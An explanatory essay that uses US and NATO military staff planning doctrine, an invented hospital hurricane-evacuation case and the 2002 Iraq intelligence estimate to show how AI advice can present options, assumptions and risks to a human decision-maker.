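# What Military Staff Procedure Teaches About Structuring AI Advice for High-Stakes Decisions

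## What does a military staff owe the person who decides?

A military staff is the group of officers who gather information, prepare plans and advise a commander. The commander makes the decisions, holds legal authority over the force, gives its orders and answers for the result. Staffs grew up because armies became too large for one person to run. Nobody can follow the enemy's movements, count the fuel, find the hospital beds and check the law while also thinking about what the force should do next. In a US joint headquarters, where officers of several services work together, numbered directorates divide this work. J-2 handles intelligence, J-3 operations, J-4 logistics and J-5 plans, and a chief of staff keeps them to one timetable. A logistics director may send instructions to supply units every day, but does so in the commander's name.

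One reason to keep advice separate from decisions is accountability. US commanders can delegate authority but keep the responsibility, and if a committee of directorates made the decision, nobody would answer for it. The other reason is that the hardest questions in a plan tend to fall outside any one specialist's expertise. A logistics officer can work out how much fuel a fast advance would burn, and an intelligence officer can estimate how the enemy would respond, but neither has any special standing to judge how many casualties an earlier finish is worth, so someone with a mandate has to decide.

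A US commander can overrule the staff and can also set aside doctrine, the published principles and procedures that a military teaches and works from. Since January 2019, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series*, a public web page on the planning manuals, joint doctrine "constitutes official advice" and the commander's judgment is paramount in all situations.

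In return, the staff owes the commander both a set of options and a recommendation. Under US joint doctrine, planners develop several courses of action and then recommend one. A course of action is one possible way to accomplish a mission, described in enough detail for others to test and compare it. The Air Command and Staff College's *Joint Campaigning JC5520 Syllabus* (2026), for a course for mid-career officers at Maxwell Air Force Base in Alabama, covers both duties. Students develop multiple courses of action, evaluate them against criteria the commander has approved, and learn how a staff prepares its recommendation. In the next lesson, they deliver the brief that asks for approval.

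A staff officer therefore owes the commander both options and a recommendation. An officer who brought three plans without recommending one, or recommended a plan without any alternatives to compare it with, would have left the work unfinished. An older maxim known to American officers, "completed staff work", leans towards the recommendation. The phrase has been in circulation since the Second World War and means bringing the boss a finished solution that needs only a yes or a no. That suits a letter awaiting signature but works much less well for an operation, because a commander who sees only the finished solution cannot tell what the staff gave up to reach it.

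An option ordinarily means any alternative that an adviser puts before a decision-maker. US joint planners sometimes use the word more narrowly, for alternatives with different end states, which a president or defence secretary may want to see before settling the mission. Courses of action come after that and are different methods of accomplishing the same mission.

### From task to order in seven steps

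The US joint planning manual is Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning* (JP 5-0). The December 2020 edition is still widely quoted but is no longer current. An Air Command and Staff College course that ran from January to April 2026 used an edition dated 1 July 2025 throughout. Chapter III of that edition covers operational design, a method for making sense of an ill-defined problem before detailed planning starts. Chapter IV covers the joint planning process, which the college, quoting the manual, says "organizes the work of the commander, staff, subordinate commanders, and other partners".

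The process has seven steps. The first, *planning initiation*, begins when the staff receives a directive from above or a crisis develops. The commander gives initial guidance, including how much time there is. Next, in *mission analysis*, the staff works out what the force must do (including tasks that are implied but not written down), what it may not do, what planners have to assume because they cannot yet know it, and where the main risks lie. The staff then writes a mission statement and briefs the commander, who replies with guidance for the options. In *course of action development*, the staff designs several ways of carrying out the mission, each with a narrative, a sketch and a list of which units would work under whom.

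The fourth step is *analysis and wargaming*. Officers play out each course of action as a series of actions, likely reactions from the opponent and counteractions, with a red cell (the people who play the opponent) supplying the reactions. In *comparison*, the staff evaluates the courses of action against the commander's criteria, which might include speed, risk to the force or strain on supplies. During *approval*, the commander hears the decision brief and decides. In the last step, *plan or order development*, the staff turns the decision into instructions that subordinate units can carry out.

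The commander is involved in the process from the first day, giving the guidance, approving the criteria, and hearing briefs before the one that asks for a decision. Students at the Air Command and Staff College, for example, present an earlier brief on mission analysis and another on the courses of action in development. Planners also revisit earlier work. The college teaches the relationship between the first two steps as "iterative, recursive, and concurrent", and when a wargame exposes a flaw in a plan, the planners go back and revise it.

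Other headquarters use similar sequences. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) describes a seven-step "military decision-making process", with slightly different names for the steps at the beginning and end. NATO issued the current edition of its equivalent, *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (AJP-5), on 17 June 2026.

| US joint process | U.S. Army | NATO |
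|---|---|---|
| Planning initiation | Receipt of mission | Planning initiation |
| Mission analysis | Mission analysis | Mission analysis |
| Course of action development | Course of action development | Courses of action development |
| Course of action analysis and wargaming | Course of action analysis | Courses of action analysis, which includes wargaming |
| Course of action comparison | Course of action comparison | Courses of action validation and comparison |
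| Course of action approval | Course of action approval | Commander's course of action decision |
| Plan or order development | Orders production, dissemination and transition | Operation plan development |

The differences on the NATO side are modest, but a couple of them bear on advice. NATO planners validate and compare the courses of action in the same activity, after the analysis. In the US Air Force's version of the process, planners check during wargaming whether each course of action is still valid. NATO also combines the comparison with a risk assessment, and the 2026 edition builds the steps of risk management into every stage of planning. NATO includes problem framing in planning initiation and a first operations design in mission analysis, while the Americans give design its own chapter.

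NATO's name for the sixth activity, "decision", describes what is supposed to happen better than "approval", which suggests that the staff has more or less decided and wants a signature. In NATO's procedure, the decision comes with further guidance from the commander and a planning directive to subordinates.

### The decision brief, and a hospital to try it on

An invented case makes the brief easier to picture. A coastal hospital has 200 patients, and a hurricane is due in 60 hours. The director has three options:

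- evacuate everyone;
- move only the sickest, meaning those who depend on powered equipment or constant nursing, and shelter the rest in the building;
- stay, and keep all 200 patients where they are.

The three options are courses of action in the military sense because they share a mission, which is to keep the patients alive and under care through the storm and the days after it. The director has the commander's role, since she will answer to the families and the hospital's board. Her staff is whoever she can gather from nursing, transport, pharmacy and building maintenance.

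None of the options is safe. Full evacuation gets everyone away from the flood but puts frail people on the road for hours. Moving only the sickest needs fewer vehicles, but those patients are the least able to bear the journey, and the nurses would be split between two places. Staying avoids the journey but depends entirely on the walls and generators holding. Unlike a military enemy, a hurricane does not react to anybody's plan, but other hospitals along the coast do, and they will be calling the same ambulance companies.

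In a decision brief, the staff presents the options, compares them, makes a recommendation and asks the commander for a decision. The December 2020 edition of JP 5-0 includes a model agenda. The staff begins with the purpose of the brief and the enemy and friendly situation, then restates the mission and the commander's intent (a short statement of purpose and desired outcome). It reports any changes since mission analysis, including changes to assumptions. It presents the statement, sketch and organisation of forces for each course of action, along with the findings from the wargame. It then explains the criteria and method used to compare the courses of action and reports how each one did. The staff gives its recommendation last, after the commander has seen the basis for it.

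A commander may receive more than one recommendation. The 2020 agenda includes the views of the component commanders, who lead the land, air and maritime parts of the force, alongside the staff's view. Before choosing a plan, the commander can therefore hear disagreement from the people who would have to carry it out.

For the hospital, the same agenda would start with the forecast and the state of the building. The director would then hear what has changed since the morning (a bridge closure, say, or an inland hospital that has withdrawn its offer of beds), followed by the three options and the vehicles, nurses and hours each requires. Someone would report on talking through each option hour by hour to the end of the storm. The staff would show how the options compare on the things she said she cared about, and recommend one. If the head of nursing thought the recommendation was wrong, the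 director would hear that at this point.

NATO planners must also inform decision-makers, during planning, of the risk of not adequately resourcing an operation, which is less comfortable to do. In the hospital, the staff would have to be willing to tell the director, before she chooses, that full evacuation with the ambulances now under contract is a different and worse option than full evacuation with twice as many.

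### Six ways to answer

The commander weighs the staff's recommendation alongside his or her own analysis. Under the 2020 edition of JP 5-0, the commander can respond in six ways, and the director has the same six options.

If the staff recommends moving the sickest patients, she can accept the recommendation or modify it, for instance by starting six hours earlier. She can choose another option, such as staying, or combine options, such as moving the sickest now while holding buses for everyone else in case the forecast worsens. She can reject all the options and send the staff back to develop new ones, or further back to mission analysis, perhaps because nobody asked how many of the 200 patients could go home. She can also defer the decision until she has consulted particular people.

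These responses have different drawbacks. A combined option is a new plan that nobody has tested yet. Buses on standby, for example, need drivers, who may have families of their own to move. US Army practice is to wargame a course of action again if the commander has altered it substantially. This is sensible, but people tend to skip such steps when they are short of time. Rejecting every option discards most of the planning already done.

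With a deadline, deferring a decision is often riskier than it looks. Suppose the director has 60 hours and moving all 200 patients takes 36. She then has 24 hours to order a full evacuation, and if she is still consulting after that, she has lost the option without ever deciding against it. An old Army rule of thumb guards against this. It says a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time for its own planning and leave the rest to the people who must prepare and act. Under that rule, the director would decide within 20 hours, four hours before a full evacuation became impossible.

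### Three forms of AI advice

An AI adviser is an AI system that informs a decision a person makes and answers for. Its role is roughly that of the staff, although a staff officer has a reputation and a career that depend on the recommendation, and a program has neither. Its advice can take three basic forms, which the hospital director might receive as follows.

- **An answer alone.** The system recommends moving the sickest patients and gives no reasons.
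- **An answer with a rationale.** The rationale is the set of reasons an adviser gives in support of its recommendation. The system recommends moving the sickest patients because their equipment would fail first in a power cut, and because the available ambulances can carry them inland before the roads flood.
- **Several options with assumptions and risks.** The system sets out all three options. For each it states what planners are treating as true without knowing it (that the coast road stays open until a certain hour, that the generators sit above the flood level) and what could go wrong.

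The form of the advice affects which of the six responses the director can easily make. If she gets only an answer, she can accept it, reject it or put off deciding, but she can modify it only by guessing which parts matter. If she also gets a rationale, she can check it. She can telephone the ambulance company, and if it has half the vehicles the system assumed, she has reason to doubt the recommendation. But she still has not seen the rejected plans, so to pick another option or combine two, she would have to work out the alternatives herself under time pressure. If she gets several options with their assumptions and risks, she can easily make any of the six responses, but she has much more to read and more judgments to make while tired and frightened for her patients.

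That describes only what each form makes possible. A director given a page of alternatives may read only the first, and one given a bare answer may have enough experience to recall the alternatives.

A staff's decision brief does not fit neatly into any one of the three. It contains several options with their assumptions and risks, but also an answer with a rationale, because the staff has to say which option it prefers and why. An AI adviser could do the same, or it could lay out the options without stating its preference, which a staff under US joint doctrine may not do. The two designs would differ only by a paragraph at the end, but the director would have to decide whether to trust a recommendation if she had one, and rank the options herself if she didn't.

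## What makes a list of options a real choice?

A page of options is useful to the director only if at least two of them are sensible choices, whether or not the page ends with a recommendation. If it listed three versions of the same evacuation, starting at six, seven and eight in the morning, she could decide only the start time.

Military staffs screen for this before the commander sees a finished list. Planners who follow the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a US handbook for junior leaders, check that each course of action is suitable, feasible, acceptable, distinguishable and complete. NATO planners apply nearly the same five tests but call distinguishability "exclusivity". Planners have to fix or drop any course of action that fails a test, and they do not show the commander the ones they drop.

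### Five tests, tried on the hospital

A *suitable* course of action would accomplish the mission and stay within the commander's guidance. Sending every patient home is unsuitable, even though it would empty the building cheaply and within hours, because the mission is to keep the patients under care. Staying put is harder to judge because the mission includes the days after the storm. If the generators have fuel for two days and the roads could stay shut for four, staying does not accomplish the mission unless somebody finds more fuel.

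A *feasible* option is one the force can carry out with the time, space and resources it is likely to have. Full evacuation is feasible now, but it won't be once the director's 24 hours for ordering it have run out, so the staff has to repeat the test as time passes. The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) similarly requires officers to keep checking each course of action for suitability, feasibility and acceptability during wargaming, and to reject any that fails.

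A plan passes the test of *acceptability* if its likely gains outweigh its drawbacks, which for NATO planners include casualties, resources used, effects on society and probable media reaction. Suppose the doctors expect two of the frailest patients to die on the road in a full evacuation. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the storm might do to the other 198, and on how the director compares a death caused by moving someone with a death she failed to prevent. Staff who apply this test make part of her decision for her, and if they drop the plan, she may never hear of it. NATO planners partly address this problem by reviewing their tentative courses of action with the commander, who can add or rule out options before the planners work them out in detail. But they run the tests before that review, so a director following the same procedure would have to think of the dropped plan herself.

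A *complete* course of action must answer who, what, when, where and why, and to a limited extent how. "Move the sickest" is incomplete because someone still has to list the patients, get a receiving hospital to agree, decide which nurses travel, and say who runs the building after they leave. Incomplete plans also distort the comparison, since they tend to look less demanding until somebody counts what they need.

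Planners can apply those four tests to a single plan, but *distinguishability* depends on the rest of the list. The US handbook requires courses of action to differ significantly, for instance in how the force manoeuvres, how planners divide the operation into phases, how they use the reserve, or which units work under whom. NATO planners want each course of action to differ enough from the others to "clearly differentiate its comparative advantages and disadvantages". The hospital's three options pass this test because they put patients in different places during the storm and expose them to different dangers.

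The options are still narrow because they differ only in how many people leave. Nobody has proposed moving the patients to the upper floors and parking a hired generator on high ground. *Risk-Decision Methodology*, a U.S. Army article for planners, describes a way to find such alternatives. Planners take a risk, list ways to counter it, and build courses of action from the list. To counter enemy air defences, for example, they could suppress the guns with artillery or use a deception to draw the enemy's attention elsewhere. The article warns planners against coming up with only one counter. For the hospital, the risk might be that floodwater stops the generators. The staff could counter it by moving the patients, moving the power supply, or reducing the number of people who depend on power, but only the first is on the director's list.

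### Different ends and different means

All five tests take the mission as given, but sometimes the decision-maker still has to settle the mission. Suppose the hospital's board has not decided whether to keep the emergency department open to the town during the hurricane or close it and care only for the 200 patients already inside. US joint planners would call these two *options* because they have different end states. Only the first would leave the town with a working emergency department after the storm. Each option has its own courses of action. If the department closes, the director can choose among her existing three. If it stays open, she cannot send all her doctors inland, and the best plan might be one that nobody has drawn up, such as moving the present patients out to free beds for the injured.

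The 2017 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* required combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace, to provide "multiple feasible options" for decisions by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the defence secretary. It also added a requirement to identify the operational and strategic risks for decision-makers.

Leaders need to see both end states and courses of action because what they want depends partly on what they would have to sacrifice for it. If a president sees only courses of action, somebody else has already picked the aim. A president who sees only end states may pick one that no available force can achieve. The two levels are linked because a staff can hardly call an end state feasible until it has worked out at least one way to reach it.

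The wording of a request to an AI adviser can cause the same problem. If the director asks for the best ways to evacuate, she will probably get several ways to evacuate, because her request leaves out the board's question about the emergency department and her own about whether to leave at all.

### The throwaway option

A staff that has to produce three courses of action, and already knows which it prefers, can develop that one properly and add two that nobody would choose. A handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned calls this a "common pitfall". The handbook draws on observations from deployed units and from trainers at the Army's combat training centres, so this is a judgment from experience, not a measured rate. Tiredness and a deadline are enough to produce a weak option, though an adviser can also plant one on purpose to steer the decision.

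The distinguishability test should catch throwaways, but not if the staff checks only that the plans look different. Suppose the hospital's list included evacuating everyone to a second inland hospital, no safer from the storm than the first and twice as far away. That plan is different and could be complete and feasible, but the journey would be worse and cost more, with no advantage in return. Decision theorists call such an option *dominated*, meaning that another option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

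NATO's wording is helpful because it refers to comparative advantages. The director could ask her staff what each plan on the list does better than the plan they prefer. They would have no answer for the more distant hospital. They would have one for moving only the sickest, even though it is not the best of the three at anything, because it is cheaper and puts fewer people on the road than full evacuation, and is safer in the storm than staying.

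The question will not expose every throwaway plan, because a bad plan may have one trivial advantage. A good plan can also look bad because the staff gave it two lines and the favourite a page, though requiring every plan to be complete should deal with that. If only one plan survives, the director is better off knowing that than seeing it next to two throwaways.

### Scoring the survivors

US Army staffs choose the criteria for comparing courses of action before they have any plans to score. During mission analysis, the executive officer, who runs the staff, proposes criteria and weights, and the commander adjusts them. According to the handbook, this helps remove a source of bias. If the director's staff chose criteria after seeing the plans, anyone who wanted to stay could give cost more weight to favor that option.

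NATO commanders may revise the criteria when they review the tentative plans, but the staff should then apply the same criteria and weights to every plan. In the Army's wargames, officers also must not defend a plan just because they developed it, and they must wait until the game is over to compare plans.

Staffs often compare courses of action with a *decision matrix*, a table that sets each one against a list of criteria. The Marine Corps University's *6-16 Rank Comparison* teaches a version in which the staff ranks the courses of action on each criterion, with 1 for the best, and adds up the ranks. The one with the lowest total is favoured. A staff can also give some criteria more weight by multiplying their ranks before adding.

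Suppose the director has approved three criteria: safety in the storm, safety in transit, and cost.

| | Evacuate everyone | Move the sickest | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety in the storm | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Safety in transit | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cost | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total, equal weights** | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| **Total, storm safety counted double** | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total, storm safety counted triple** | 9 | 10 | 11 |

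With equal weights, staying ranks first in the matrix. If storm safety counts double, all three plans tie, and if it counts triple, full evacuation ranks first. The forecast, the ambulances and the generators are the same in all three cases, so the change in ranking comes only from the weight given to storm safety.

If *w* is the weight on storm safety, the totals are *w* + 6 for evacuating, 2*w* + 4 for moving the sickest and 3*w* + 2 for staying. Staying wins when *w* is below 2, and evacuating wins when it is above 2. Moving the sickest can never win outright, because its total is always halfway between the other two.

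That is partly a result of using ranks, which show the order of the plans but not the distances between them. Suppose the staff expected no storm deaths after a full evacuation, one after moving only the sickest, and twenty if everybody stayed. The ranks would be 1, 2 and 3. They would be the same if the middle figure were nineteen, though the director would surely see that as a different decision.

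The choice of criteria can also act as a hidden weight. The three plans rank in the same order on safety in transit and on cost, so using both criteria counts twice against moving anybody. If the staff dropped cost, the three plans would tie at 4 under equal weights.

### How the Army corrected its own arithmetic

Weights are confusing in a system where lower scores are better, and the U.S. Army's manual had them wrong. In April 2016 the Army issued replacement pages for *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations*, with a notice that the change "corrects errors in how to weight evaluation criteria". The notice did not specify the errors. In the new pages, more important criteria get higher weights, while lower ranks and totals are still better.

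Captain Jonathan Schropfer (2016) explained in *Army Chemical Review* why the correct method feels backwards. A rank measures how far a plan is from the best available on a criterion, and a weight multiplies the penalty for falling short, so an important criterion needs a large weight. An officer who reasons that small numbers are good, and so gives the important criterion the small weight, gets the opposite of the intended result. If the hospital's staff made this mistake, leaving storm safety at 1 and doubling the other two criteria, the totals would be 13 for evacuating, 10 for moving the sickest and 7 for staying. Staying would have the best score, even though the staff considered storm safety most important.

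Schropfer also warned against making a weight too large. In one example, plan A is better on the most important criterion and plan B is better on the other three, which have weights of 3, 2 and 1. If the most important criterion has a weight of 6, the plans tie at 18 and the staff recommends A because it is better on that criterion. With a weight of 5, B wins with the lower total, 16 to 17. His rule is that the largest weight should be smaller than the sum of the others by at least one. With only three criteria, giving extra weight to any one breaks the rule.

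The hospital has three criteria, so even doubling the weight of storm safety is too much by this standard and produces the tie in the table. The rule's arithmetic is sound for two plans, because above the limit one criterion decides the result regardless of the others. But arithmetic cannot show whether one criterion should decide. A director who thinks that no saving justifies leaving patients in a flood has not made a weighting error, and she does not need a matrix to reach that judgment.

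The Army's corrected sample compares two plans on five criteria, and the second wins by just one point, 7 to 8 without weights and 10 to 11 with them. If the staff reversed only its judgment about which plan made better use of artillery and other fires, the first plan would win by the same margin.

The Marine Corps lesson describes ranking as a method that "minimizes perceptual bias and intuitive insight". But the Army's manual warns that the process may rest on "highly subjective judgments that can change dramatically", and that commanders and staffs cannot rely solely on the result. It adds that comparing plans criterion by criterion is probably more useful than comparing totals. The hospital case suggests the Army's manual is right. NATO staffs use whichever method the commander prefers, including prose or one-word ratings, so a commander can avoid totals. They should also rate each plan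 against the most likely and the most dangerous thing the enemy might do. For the hospital, these would be the forecast track and the worst plausible one.

The most useful thing the director can get from the matrix is the tipping point. Her staff could tell her that, on these rankings, evacuation comes out ahead if she cares more than twice as much about safety in the storm as about each of the other criteria, and staying comes out ahead if she cares less. That gives her a specific judgment to argue with, which the totals "7, 6, 5" do not. An AI adviser could calculate the tipping point as easily as the totals.

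### How varied are the options that language models write?

A language model can produce ten options in seconds, so a long list is no evidence of a real choice. Researchers have mostly measured the variety of model output on creative writing and open-ended questions, not operational plans, but the results give some reason for caution.

Jiang, Chai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put open-ended questions from real users to dozens of models and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Individual models repeated themselves, and different models gave strikingly similar answers. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river or a weaver. A director who asks a second AI system for a fresh view might therefore get much the same list.

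But text similarity is a poor measure of how much plans differ, because two evacuation plans can share nearly every word and still send patients to different destinations. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee, Holm and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure closer to the planners' test. It collects several answers to the same prompt, groups those that are functionally equivalent, meaning that a user who had seen one would gain little from another, and counts the groups. The 20 models tested produced significantly less variety than human writers did, and larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. For the hospital, two plans would count as one if they moved the same patients to the same place at the same time, however different the wording.

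Training seems to be part of the cause. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2025) argues that the people who rate models' answers tend to prefer familiar text, so models learn to give the most typical response. It proposes asking for several answers at once, each with an estimate of its probability. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly. *NoveltyBench* also reports more variety when the model could see its earlier answers and was asked for a different one.

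Newer models have since replaced the ones in these experiments, and a gain measured on poems and jokes may not carry over to ambulances, so the figures are a poor guide to what a hospital would get today. The techniques are easy to try, however. The director's staff could also borrow the Army's method and ask the system for different ways to counter a particular risk, then for one course of action built on each. That method was meant for human planners, so its effect on a model's list would need testing. Either way, the staff would still have to put each plan through the other four tests, since a plan may be unusual because it would not work.

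## How are assumptions and risks stated so that they can be checked?

A course of action can pass all five tests and still fail because something the staff assumed to be true turns out to be false. Planners cannot avoid making assumptions, because they have to start work before they know what an enemy will do or whether a port will be open.

NATO and US joint planners accept an assumption only if it is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. In the hospital's plan, "The coast road will stay open until 12 hours before the storm" could pass all three tests, because it fits the forecast, could well be true, and nobody can schedule ambulances without a closing time. "The inland hospital has 40 free beds" fails because it is unnecessary to assume something that staff can check by phone.

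NATO planners also must not assume away a critical problem, such as an adversary's capabilities, or credit their own side with capabilities and successes it is unlikely to have. Almost any plan looks feasible if planners assume the enemy won't fire its missiles. The hospital would make the same mistake by assuming that the hurricane will turn out to sea, or that the ambulance company will find twice as many vehicles.

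The assumption that the generators will stay dry comes close to breaking this rule, because the plan to stay depends on it and flooding is the main danger of staying. If the staff wrote it down and then planned as though no flood could happen, they would have assumed away that danger. They can reasonably keep the assumption only if they also work out what happens if it is false, and prepare for that.

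### From assumption to fact, or to another plan

Suppose the storm is 60 hours away and the staff has just listed that assumption under the plan to stay. The staff next turns it into an *information requirement*, a question that someone must answer because a plan or decision depends on it. NATO staffs propose the most important of these questions to the commander, and only the commander can approve them as critical. Staffs tie each critical question to a *decision point*, a time or event at which the commander must decide whether to change the plan.

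The hospital director needs to know whether water will reach the generators. The head of maintenance can measure how high the generators stand, and the weather service can estimate how high the water will rise. The director asks the head of maintenance to compare the two heights and report by hour 18. The director's decision point is hour 20, the deadline set by the one-third rule.

If the staff learns that the generators are well above any likely flood, it can replace the assumption with a fact. If it learns that they will flood, the director switches to a *branch*, an alternative the staff prepared in advance. Here the branch is full evacuation, which works only if someone has already reserved the ambulances and the inland beds. If there is no answer by hour 20, the director has to decide without one.

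The branch she needs also depends on when the forecast worsens. If it worsens at hour 30, it is too late for full evacuation, and she would need a different branch, such as using the upper floors and a hired generator.

NATO headquarters can send a small reconnaissance team to the region early in planning, partly to confirm key assumptions. The director could likewise send somebody to drive the coast road. NATO planners also need to take particular care with assumptions handed down from the strategic level, because they can easily mistake an assumption in a superior's guidance for a fact. If the county's emergency office has told every hospital that the road will stay open, the director should find out whether the office knows this or is assuming it too.

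Under US joint doctrine, planners should also examine the whole plan twice during wargaming, once as if an assumption will prove true and once as if it will prove false. The plan to stay works if the generators stay dry, but if they flood, 200 patients are in a dark building with the roads shut. If the kitchen supplier doesn't deliver on Thursday, the patients get cold meals, so the staff knows to worry about the generators instead. However, ten assumptions that can each hold or fail give 1,024 combinations, which is more than any staff can examine in 20 hours.

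### Rating a risk for each option

Each assumption may point to a risk. NATO planners check whether they have already identified that risk and add it if they have not. During mission analysis they describe each risk by its source, cause and consequences, but they do not rate it yet, because its likelihood and impact depend on courses of action they have not developed. Once the courses of action have passed the viability tests, planners rate every risk separately for each one. For the hospital, part of the result might look like this:

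| Risk | Evacuate everyone | Move the sickest | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floodwater stops the generators | Unlikely, minor harm | Unlikely, serious harm | Unlikely, catastrophic harm |
| A frail patient dies on the road | Likely, serious harm | Likely, serious harm | Cannot happen |

The flood is equally likely in all three columns because the choice of plan does not affect it, but the harm it would do differs greatly. A single entry reading "flooding: medium" would not show that difference.

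Planners also look for triggers and indicators, the signs that a risk is growing. For the hospital's flood risk, the director could have someone check each part of a statement that gave the cause (a storm surge more than three metres high), the likelihood (about one in five), the consequence (equipment for the sickest patients switches to batteries) and the sign to watch for (the reading on the harbour gauge).

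The commander decides how much risk to accept. NATO planners recommend the course of action most likely to succeed among those that stay within the commander's attitude to risk and acceptable costs. The commander also decides which precautions to take and, when announcing the decision, should explain which risks he or she has accepted. The hospital's staff can therefore tell the director that the chance of a flood is one in five, but she must decide whether that risk is acceptable.

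### The assumptions nobody wrote down

These procedures help only with assumptions that someone has noticed. RAND, a US research institute, developed a way of looking for the rest while helping the U.S. Army plan up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) counts an assumption as important if negating it would significantly change the plan. Dewar's 2002 book of the same title calls the assumptions on which a plan's success most depends *load-bearing*. An assumption is *vulnerable* if plausible events could overturn it during the period the plan covers.

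The method starts from a finished plan. Planners list its assumptions and pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, which makes the list much shorter. In the hospital's plan to stay, "the generators will stay dry" is both. "The walls will hold" is load-bearing but not very vulnerable if the building is modern concrete, and "the kitchen supplier will deliver" is vulnerable but not very load-bearing.

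Planners then prepare three things for each assumption on the short list:

- A **signpost** is an event or threshold that shows the assumption is failing. At the hospital it could be a surge forecast above three metres.
- A **shaping action** makes the assumption more likely to hold, such as sandbagging the generator room.
- A **hedging action** prepares for its failure, such as hiring a second generator and parking it uphill.

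Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost should be unambiguous and that an opponent should not be able to fake it. Faking is less of a concern when planning for a hurricane than for an army. Hedging takes more thought than shaping, because planners have to replan as though the assumption had already failed. This resembles the US rule of reviewing a plan as if the assumption were false, except that hedging identifies actions to take now.

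Dewar suggests looking for unwritten assumptions by showing the list to someone new with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of." The newcomer may add an assumption so obvious that the planners missed it. For example, a night porter might ask who has the key to the fuel store. Red teams, whose job is to challenge a staff's reasoning, do this more formally.

A new plan can also bring new assumptions. In Dewar's example, a company modernises its factory to match a competitor, and now depends on equipment arriving on time and on interest rates staying stable for three years. The hospital's hired generator likewise helps only if the supplier can deliver it before the wind strengthens.

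There is little evidence that the method improves results. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can "prove" a planning method, and propose judging theirs by whether planners find it useful. According to Dewar, a typical application finds at least one or two hidden assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000, for instance, a manufacturer's head of planning had not noticed that the company's plans appeared to depend on the economic boom continuing. The market fell before the company had fully worked through what a downturn would mean. These accounts are good evidence that the method finds assumptions, but they come from its developer and have no comparison group, so they are weak evidence that finding those assumptions helps organisations do better.

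### The tanker trucks in Iraq

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for policymakers, on Iraq's weapons. They judged that Iraq had restarted producing chemical weapons and probably held up to 500 metric tons of them. After the invasion, investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, and they found no credible sign that it had produced any since. In *Case Study*, the opening chapter of its 2005 report, a presidential commission traced the error.

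Much of the judgment about Iraq's chemical weapons depended on satellite pictures of trucks. The pictures showed a distinctive type of tanker at suspect sites, and Iraq had used such tankers to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts inferred that the trucks were moving chemical weapons again. They then inferred from the number of shipments that Iraq had already deployed the weapons with its forces, and from that deployment that it had restarted production within the past year.

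If the trucks were doing something else, the whole argument failed. After the war, analysts looked again at the pictures from one of the most suspicious sites and concluded that they showed ordinary maintenance and supply work. Even the apparent increase in shipments may have been partly a result of the United States taking more satellite pictures of the sites from March 2002.

The commission called this *layering*, which means building one judgment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. If each of the three inferences had an 80% chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones were right, the conclusion would have had a 51% chance. A policymaker who read only that Iraq had restarted production could not have told whether the agencies meant 51% or 95%.

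The judgment about the trucks rested on a broader assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons. *Case Study* calls this a reasonable hypothesis, given Iraq's record, but says that over time it "hardened into a presumption". Analysts took contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. When Iraq said, truthfully, that some aluminium tubes were for rockets, they treated the statement as a cover story for a nuclear programme. In Dewar's terms, the assumption had no signpost, because almost nothing Iraq could have said would have counted against it.

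Clearly labelled assumptions could have shown policymakers how little evidence there was, though they might not have produced the right answer. The commission thought that even an analysis of Saddam Hussein's political situation would probably not have changed the agencies' judgments. The estimate did contain caveats, but one of them came on page 13, after the text had twice stated that Iraq's nuclear programme was under way again. In it, the agencies admitted that they knew less about the programme than they had before the 1991 Gulf War.

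The estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 both prompted reforms. According to a research note from the US National Intelligence University (NIU), Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring evaluation of how well intelligence products express uncertainty, and a 2007 directive, ICD 203, turned this into standards for analysts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued the current version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015 and amended it in 2022.

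Under these standards, analysts should state an assumption explicitly if an argument depends on it or if it fills an important gap in the information. They should explain what follows for their judgments if the assumption is wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change those judgments. An analyst applying this to the trucks would have had to write that the production judgment depended on the tankers carrying chemical weapons, and that little else supported it if they carried water.

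ODNI also requires analysts to keep likelihood apart from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how well supported that estimate is. Analysts should not state both in the same sentence. A hospital engineer might report that the generators are unlikely to flood, and then separately that he has low confidence in this because his only survey of the site is 20 years old. The director should respond to the two statements differently. The low confidence is a reason to order a new survey.

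### What a check is worth

The generator assumption matters enough to quantify. This comparison leaves out the plan to move only the sickest and scores the harm from each outcome on a scale where 100 is the worst. Staying scores 0 if the generators stay dry and 100 if they flood. Evacuating scores 15 whether or not they flood, because of the money, the distress and the danger of the journey. The chance of a flood is 20%.

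| | Generators stay dry (80%) | Generators flood (20%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| **Evacuate** | 15 | 15 | 15 |

A plan's expected cost is the sum of each possible cost multiplied by its probability. Evacuating has an expected cost of 15, compared with 20 for staying. If *p* is the chance of a flood, staying has an expected cost of 100*p*, so the two plans tie when *p* is 15%. Below that, the advice to the director changes to staying.

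Suppose the head of maintenance could tell her for certain whether the generators will flood. Without his answer, she would evacuate and lose 15. There is an 80% chance he would tell her that she can safely stay, which would save the whole 15. His answer is therefore worth 0.8 × 15, or 12, which is most of what she would lose by evacuating. She should be willing to go to a lot of trouble to get it before hour 24, after which it is worth nothing for this choice.

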